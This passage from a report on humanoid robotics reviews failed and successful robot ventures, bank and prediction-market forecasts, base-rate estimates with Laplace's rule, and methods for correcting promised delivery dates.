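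Alphabet also tried again with Intrinsic, a company that makes software instead of robots. Intrinsic left the X laboratory in 2021 and makes tools for programming factory arms. In 2022 it bought Vicarious, a start-up that applied AI to robot arms, and most of the business side of Open Robotics, which maintained ROS. Intrinsic cut about a fifth of its staff in January 2023, the same month that Alphabet closed Everyday Robots. In February 2026 it became part of Google to work more closely with the Gemini models.

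OpenAI reorganised its robotics team in a similar way nine months later. In 2013 Google bought companies that built complete machines and tried to combine them. Now Google and OpenAI are both moving robotics closer to the people who build general AI models. Google can supply its models to other companies' robots, so if one robot maker fails, it can supply another.

### Closures

K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up, wanted to sell a cheap humanoid with freely published designs. It took more than $2 million in preorders for a robot priced from about $9,000, but could not raise the money to manufacture it. In November 2025 it closed, cancelled the orders and refunded deposits. Its customers never received the robot, so the closure is not evidence of whether they would have found it useful.

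The French company Enchanted Tools has also closed. Jérôme Monceaux, a co-founder of Aldebaran, started it in 2021 to make Mirokaï, a robot with a cartoon face that greets people and carries things in places such as hospitals. Aldebaran's Pepper robot had been used for similar work, and Aldebaran had closed in 2025.

More closures are likely. In November 2025 China's main economic planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products, and that a bubble could form. The five largest sellers had about 85 percent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026. All the others together sold about 2,400 robots, an average of 16 each if there were 150 of them. Most could fail even if humanoids turn out to be very useful, just as iRobot went bankrupt while robot vacuum cleaners continued to sell.

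### How this wave differs from that of 2013

Robot prices have fallen sharply. Willow Garage sold the PR2 for $400,000, while Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) puts entry-level humanoids at $8,000 to $10,000. These are 120 to 140 centimetres tall, weigh 30 to 40 kilograms and do only simple tasks, so they are not equivalent to a PR2, but a school or a rental company can afford one. Smart Analytics Global forecasts about $1.6 billion in revenue from nearly 60,000 robots in 2026, an average of about $27,000 per robot.

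Those prices were possible because a new company in China can buy motors, gears and batteries from firms that also supply electric cars and drones, whereas Schaft had to develop its own powerful actuators. The same supply chain can delay companies elsewhere, as Tesla found with its magnets. An Optimus contains about 10,000 parts, so a shortage of any one can slow the whole production line.

Some of the companies also have real income, which Boston Dynamics lacked in its first years under SoftBank. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan (about $58 million) on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that came from four-legged robots. Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange the same year. A company that earns a profit from laboratories and shows does not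 depend on one impatient owner, and can keep working on robot hands for longer than Google's teams could.

So many companies now make humanoid robots that one company's decision can no longer stop much of the field's work, as Google's did when it employed some of the best engineers. But the field now depends heavily on China, whose customers account for more than 85 percent of demand. A change in Chinese policy or a loss of confidence among Chinese investors could therefore cause many closures at once.

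Robots are still weak at manipulation. Andy Rubin considered moving hands and arms a solved problem in 2013, but in 2026 Tesla's engineers still named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the robot. Like the best-selling robots of the 2010s, most humanoids sold this year can justify their cost while doing little manipulation.

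## What the record implies for today's predictions

Humanoid robots are selling faster than many analysts expected, yet makers still struggle to build hands that last. A forecaster who extrapolates from sales will probably be too hopeful, and one who looks only at closures since 2010 may miss a real change in the technology. A simple method uses both kinds of evidence:

1. Write down the claim's exact wording, its date and the milestone it concerns: a demonstration, a paid trial, sustained outside use, deployment at scale or an effect on the economy.
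2. Choose a reference class and work out how often similar ventures succeeded.
3. Multiply the promised wait by the slip ratio of similar promises.
4. Adjust the result for evidence that earlier ventures lacked.

### Forecasts still open

Sergey Levine, who worked on Google's arm farm before co-founding Physical Intelligence, is one of the few robot-learning founders to give a date for household robots. In September 2025, his median estimate for when robots would be able to run households entirely on their own was 2030, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

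To meet the criteria of the Manifold prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a robot must be able to do at least five of six kinds of chore, including laundry, cooking and pet care, in a variety of homes before 2030. It may take up to five times as long as a person but can fail at no more than 5 percent of chores, and independent reviewers or case studies must document the results. Figure's robots failed at 44 percent of jobs in unfamiliar homes in 2026. Traders' estimate of the probability fell from 67 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in December, but the deadline was also a year closer, so the drop doesn't mean they thought robots were getting worse.

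Metaculus (2024), a site where people submit forecasts without betting, has a similar question about when a reliable household robot will exist. Another Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, is about a less demanding product, which only has to learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000. The estimated probability for this second question rose from 45 percent in October 2025 to 74 percent in July 2026.

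The wording of a question can affect the forecast more than the robot does. In June 2026, Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* gave Optimus a 17 percent chance of going on public sale by the end of the year. But the rules also accept "another humanoid robot", and Unitree already sells one for $13,500, so a literal reader could argue that the event has happened. Metaculus (2024) asks more simply when Tesla's robots will be available to US consumers.

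Brooks made the main opposing forecast in March 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe to be near people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems. "Pathetic" is hard to score, and Brooks has since added that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. A standard test, such as the one that scores artificial hands on 26 tasks, would make his forecast easier to check.

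| Forecast | Latest estimate | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shows its humanoid in public | 2027 | Demonstration |
| Robots can run a household alone (Levine) | Median of 2030 | Demonstration |
| Reliable household robot before 2030 (Manifold) | 49 percent in December 2025 | Demonstration in real homes |
| Reliable household robot (Metaculus) | Median of August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038 | Demonstration |
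| Robot that learns from video on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus) | 74 percent in July 2026 | First sales, comparable to a paid trial |
| Tesla robots available to US consumers (Metaculus) | Median of May 2029 | First sales, comparable to a paid trial |
| Robots in use remain far less dexterous than people (Brooks) | Beyond 2036 | Sustained outside use |

### How banks revised their forecasts

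Banks forecast how many humanoids companies will ship. These are forecasts of production and sales at scale, because a robot used only for dancing still counts as a shipment. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast in August 2026, according to 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast twice by June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). Fortune (2026) published Bank of America's figures in March.

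| Bank | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 | Shipments in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 51,000, raised to 75,000 | 256,000, raised to 890,000 | 1.4 million, raised to 6.5 million |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 14,000, raised to 28,000, then 50,000 | 262,000, raised to 446,000 | Not given |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | Not given |

If makers ship as many humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 as the 16,000 they shipped in the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, nearly all from China. That would be close to Morgan Stanley's latest forecast and more than three times its first. Makers would have to ship 37,000 in the last quarter to reach Goldman Sachs's forecast and 52,000 to reach Bank of America's.

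Goldman Sachs has also raised its revenue forecast. It first expected a market of at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years, with a best case of $154 billion by 2035 if makers completely overcame obstacles of design, usefulness, technology, price and public acceptance. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) attributes the increase to $38 billion mainly to surprising progress in AI. Manufacturing costs had also fallen by 40 percent in a year, when the analysts had expected 15 to 20 percent. The 2026 forecast is $138 billion, only 10 percent below the original best case, although makers have not overcome most of the obstacles. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, expects about a ninth as much, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*.

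These increases followed a surge in sales, and the International Federation of Robotics made its most excessive forecasts for factory robots after similar surges. Two other rapid expansions suggest more modest growth. SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38 percent a year for eight years, a rate Brooks considers very high for a complex technology and admits he did not foresee. Amazon's warehouse fleet grew by about 54 percent a year between 2014 and 2023. If humanoid shipments grew at those rates from 54,000 in 2026, they would reach between 196,000 and 307,000 in 2030. That range includes Goldman Sachs' old forecast but not its new one.

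Humanoid robot shipments would have to double every year to reach Goldman Sachs' new forecast. They more than tripled in 2026, so this is possible. But Amazon was its own customer, and SpaceX launched about half of its rockets for itself, while most humanoid makers have to persuade other companies to buy.

Forecasts for humanoids in homes are harder to believe. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters together estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Bank of America's figures for 2026 and 2030, assuming steady growth between them, imply only about 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes over those five years. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 percent of US households by 2030, which would take roughly 13 million robots.

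Morgan Stanley is bolder about the distant future but more cautious about homes. It expects a billion humanoids in use by 2050, enough to affect the whole economy, but also warns of excess capacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts fairly slow adoption until the mid-2030s and only 80 million humanoids in homes by 2050.

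### Ventures and base rates

The table covers 23 ventures whose outcomes are clear enough to count. A venture with one main job counts as a success if paying customers other than the maker kept using its robots for real work. A venture that aimed at many jobs counts as a success only if customers kept using the same robot for several of them. Many ventures failed for more than one reason, so choosing the main one is a judgement.

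| Venture | Aim | Outcome | Success | Main cause of closure or sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Garage | Many jobs | Closed; laboratories kept its robots | No | Technology |
| Google's 2013 robotics division | Many jobs | Broke up in 2015 | No | Organisation |
| Rethink Robotics | Many jobs | Closed in 2018 | No | Technology |
| SoftBank's Pepper | Many jobs | Production stopped in 2020 | No | Demand |
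| Jibo | Many jobs | Sold its assets in 2018 | No | Demand |
| Kuri | Many jobs | Production stopped in 2018 | No | Demand |
| OpenAI's first robotics team | Many jobs | Closed in 2020 | No | Organisation |
| Everyday Robots | Many jobs | Closed in 2023 | No | Organisation |
| K-Scale Labs | Many jobs | Closed in 2025 | No | Money |
| Enchanted Tools | Many jobs | Closed | No | Unclear |
| Kiva | One job | Served retailers, then Amazon | Yes | None |
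| iRobot | One job | Sold over 50 million robots; bankrupt in 2025 | Yes | Demand |
| Universal Robots | One job per customer | Over 25,000 arms sold | Yes | None |
| Boston Dynamics | One job per product | Spot and Stretch in use; changed owners three times | Yes | Organisation |
| Berkshire Grey | One job | Sold warehouse systems; SoftBank bought it in 2023 | Yes | Demand |
| Waymo | One job | More than 500,000 paid rides a week | Yes | None |
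| Anki | Entertainment | Sold toys, then closed in 2019 | No | Money |
| Seven Dreamers | One job | Bankrupt in 2019 before general sale | No | Technology |
| Sarcos | One job | Dropped its main hardware in 2023 | No | Unclear |
| Uber's self-driving unit | One job | Went to Aurora in 2020 | No | Money |
| Argo AI | One job | Closed in 2022 | No | Money |
| Cruise | One job | Taxi service ended in 2024 | No | Organisation |
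| Apple's car | One job | Project ended in 2024 | No | Organisation |

None of the ten ventures that aimed at many jobs succeeded, but ten failures do not prove that success is impossible. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, allows for this by estimating the chance of success in the next case as

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first case. For no successes in ten cases, it gives 1/12, or 8 percent.

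| Reference class | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventures that aimed at many jobs | 0 | 10 | 8% |
| The same ten, plus Kiva and Waymo | 2 | 12 | 21% |
| The five that ended over technology or demand | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| All other ventures in the table | 6 | 13 | 47% |
| All other ventures, without Kiva and Waymo | 4 | 11 | 38% |
| All ventures in the table | 6 | 23 | 28% |

Adding Kiva and Waymo to the first ten ventures more than doubles the estimate, but it is unfair to add these successes and leave out Cruise and Argo. Adding them also changes the question, because neither Kiva nor Waymo built a robot for many jobs. Counting only the five ventures that ended over technology or demand raises the estimate from 8 to 14 percent only because fewer cases remain, and adds no evidence that the robots would have worked.

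The estimates also depend on how success is defined. According to Brooks, one of Rethink's Sawyer robots had logged 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years of continuous work, when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. If long service in a single job were enough to count as success, Rethink would qualify and the first estimate would rise to 17 percent.

An estimate of one company's chance of success is too low for the whole field, because only one company has to succeed. Under Laplace's assumption, after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next m ventures all fail is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). Suppose 10 ventures have failed and 20 serious ones are now trying. The chance that all 20 fail is 11/31, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. The formula allows for the possibility that they all face the same obstacle, but it doesn't predict when a success would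 happen, and the number 20 is an assumption.

### Correcting a promised date

Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had begun making Optimus and expected the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027, about 14 months later. Self-driving promises had a median slip ratio of at least 2.1, which would move the deliveries to spring 2029. A more cautious ratio of 3 would extend the wait to 42 months, with deliveries beginning in spring 2030.

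This calculation restarts the clock in 2026. Counting instead from August 2021, when Tesla first said the robot could go on sale within 28 months, three times that wait ends in August 2028. That date is more realistic if Tesla mostly has to set up production, and spring 2030 is more realistic if it still has a hard problem to solve. Tesla's engineers still name the hand and its gears as problems, so August 2028 looks optimistic. Spring 2030 would be 3.7 times the original wait, a multiple that three of the eight self-driving promises have already exceeded.

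Levine's 2030 date is a median rather than a promise, so it needs more careful interpretation. He gave a 50 percent chance that the robots would arrive later. If the wait from September 2025 to the end of 2030 doubled, they would arrive in early 2036, which is later than the Metaculus median but still within the forecasters' range.

Some forecasts turn out too pessimistic. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, has said the company expected its robots to take about five years to do something valuable for a business, but that it deployed some much sooner. That was a first deployment, so it is not a reason to predict earlier deployment at scale.

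### Updating on new evidence

A one-in-12 chance equals odds of 1 to 11. To update those odds on new evidence, a forecaster multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the venture will succeed than if it will fail.

Impressive demonstrations have a low likelihood ratio because failed ventures gave them too. At least four of the ten failed ventures did: Willow Garage's robot plugged itself into the wall, Google's Schaft won a DARPA contest, OpenAI's hand solved a Rubik's Cube, and Everyday Robots' machines sorted waste. If we assume that 90 percent of successful ventures would give such a demonstration, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which raises the chance of success from 8 to 17 percent.

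Robots that finish whole jobs in unfamiliar homes are better evidence, since none of the ten earlier ventures had them. But a venture that will fail can use the same new AI models as one that will succeed, so this ratio may not be very large either. The table shows the chance of success after updating with three assumed ratios.

| Starting estimate | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
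| 8 percent (many jobs) | 15% | 27% | 42% |
| 21 percent (with Kiva and Waymo) | 35% | 52% | 69% |

A ratio of 4 seems reasonable for the new models as a group. Applying it separately to Figure's home trials, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra would give 85 percent, but would count much of the same progress three times, because all of these systems depend on pretraining.

The estimate should also account for bad news. If robot hands that wear out in a month are half as likely in a venture that will succeed as in one that will fail, an estimate of 27 percent falls to 15. Contract renewals without a subsidy would raise it again by more than any video, since customers seldom renew contracts for robots that do no useful work.

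### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. Brooks describes them as follows:

1. Research: a new idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
2. Hype: a little-known idea can become daily business news very quickly. Advertisements for AI agents went from absent to almost everywhere on San Francisco's buses in about a year.
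3. Deployment at scale: software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer.
4. Economic change: a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of use at scale.

Brooks's own research is an example of the first. In 1985 he and a group in Toulouse independently had the idea that a robot could correct its map when it recognised a place it had already visited. He says in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the method took about 30 years to start becoming practical.

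Self-driving cars fit the research scale well. Twenty years passed between the 1987 talk about a car on a German freeway and the 2007 DARPA race, which Brooks credits with making such cars seem practical. Deployment is still early, since Waymo had 4,488 vehicles six years after opening to the public. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the number of robotaxis worldwide will grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to a million in 2030, or 170 percent a year. That growth would clearly contradict Brooks's rule for hardware.

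Kiva fits Brooks's time scales less well. It had paying customers within ten years of starting, and 13 years after buying it, Amazon had a million robots descended from Kiva's. Amazon could move this fast because it owned both the robots and the warehouses, so it didn't have to wait for thousands of other businesses to change how they worked. Hyundai and Tesla hope to do the same in their own factories. But a million robots in one company's buildings have not reshaped the economy, so Kiva doesn't contradict Brooks's last time scale.

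If modern robot learning began with the arm farm in 2016, then on Brooks's research scale, solid demonstrations of general household work would come between 2026 and 2036, and deployment at scale no earlier than the mid-2040s. These dates are rough because Brooks chose his examples knowing how long they had taken. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different mistake" but did not compare recent technologies with older ones.

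### Is the past a fair guide?

The ten ventures are a small sample, included because large companies or wide publicity made them well known. Four ended mainly for organisational or financial reasons. Equipment is also far cheaper than when most of the ten started. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030.

Models that transfer between tasks are a stronger reason to discount the record. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks, using 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Epoch AI reports that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. A company that sells only the model, as Physical Intelligence does, also depends less on whether any one robot succeeds. But Physical Intelligence still has to create its own data on robot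 movements, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

AI may also shorten the research itself, since GPT-6 Astra can build simulations and correct a robot's program after a failure. Brooks's figure of 10 to 20 years comes from a time when people did all of that work.

In February 2026, Epoch AI found that developers rarely demonstrated transfer to new objects, places and tasks, and called this the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 and the Astra models, which came out later, weaken the case that transfer is the main bottleneck, but they still fail too often at precise work to refute it.

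Manufacturing will not speed up as much as software. Goldman Sachs noted in 2024 that some robot parts need high-precision grinding machines, which are in short supply. An AI model can improve a gear's design in an afternoon, but a factory still has to make the gear, and someone has to test how long it lasts.

Proving that a robot is safe also takes time. Suppose regulators want evidence that a household robot injures someone less than once in 10 million hours. A maker would need about 30 million hours without an injury to show this with 95 percent confidence. With 100 robots working 20 hours a day, the test would take 41 years. With 10,000 robots it would take five months, so a company has to build a large fleet before it can show that its robots are safe. Lighter robots would help, since Brooks estimates that the danger from a falling humanoid grows with roughly the cube of its weight.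 A robot half as heavy would be about an eighth as dangerous, but it could not support an elderly person.

Customers are slow to change as well. Software costs almost nothing to copy, yet Brooks points out that Microsoft took until 2012 to adopt Linux, an operating system that began in 1991. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, argues in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that physical technology takes longer than people expect because of practical barriers. The Next Web reports that only a minority of buyers in China's humanoid market are satisfied with the robots available.

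The objections are strongest for the first of Brooks's time scales and weakest for the last two. Better models can bring a laboratory demonstration forward by years, but they do much less to speed up safety testing, factory construction or a customer's decision to reorganise a warehouse.

### Which forecasts to correct most

Promises to build large numbers of robots need the largest correction. Foxconn reached 4 percent of its target for robots, and Tesla built at most about a fifth of the Optimus robots it planned for 2025. It is safer to start from current production and apply a growth rate that a comparable product has sustained than to multiply the promised wait by a slip ratio, because the maker may never reach the promised number. By that method, the forecasts of more than a million household humanoids by 2030 are very unlikely to come true.

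Predicted dates for household robots that work without remote help also need a large correction, especially when the company has not yet sold one. A ratio between 2 and 3 is a reasonable start. The same goes for claims about the wider economy. In the Goldman Sachs survey that 龙 describes, about 40 percent of executives expected general-purpose robots to automate at least 10 percent of their workflows within three to five years. To meet that timeline, most of those companies would have to finish a paid trial, buy robots in quantity and reorganise their work, and very few have begun.

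Forecasts for robots that do one job in a prepared space need a smaller correction. Nearly half of the ventures in that group succeeded, and robot arms that unload lorries or pick goods already have regular customers. First sales in this group may come a year or two later than predicted, but predicting that such robots will find no customers would be a worse error.

Forecasts about test results and laboratory demonstrations are the most likely to be too cautious. The best general model's success rate on one set of real two-armed tasks doubled in two months of 2026, and a robot ran fast enough to beat people about two years before researchers expected. Anyone who predicts that robots won't manage a particular manipulation task in the laboratory until the 2030s should have a specific reason, such as the robots' lack of a sense of touch.

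Brooks's forecast about hands could be right and still leave readers too pessimistic about robots. A machine with two simple fingers, wheels and a good model might load dishwashers and fold towels for paying customers by 2036, even if its dexterity were still pathetic compared with a person's. Brooks expects successful future "humanoids" to have wheels, and many of them to have simple grippers.
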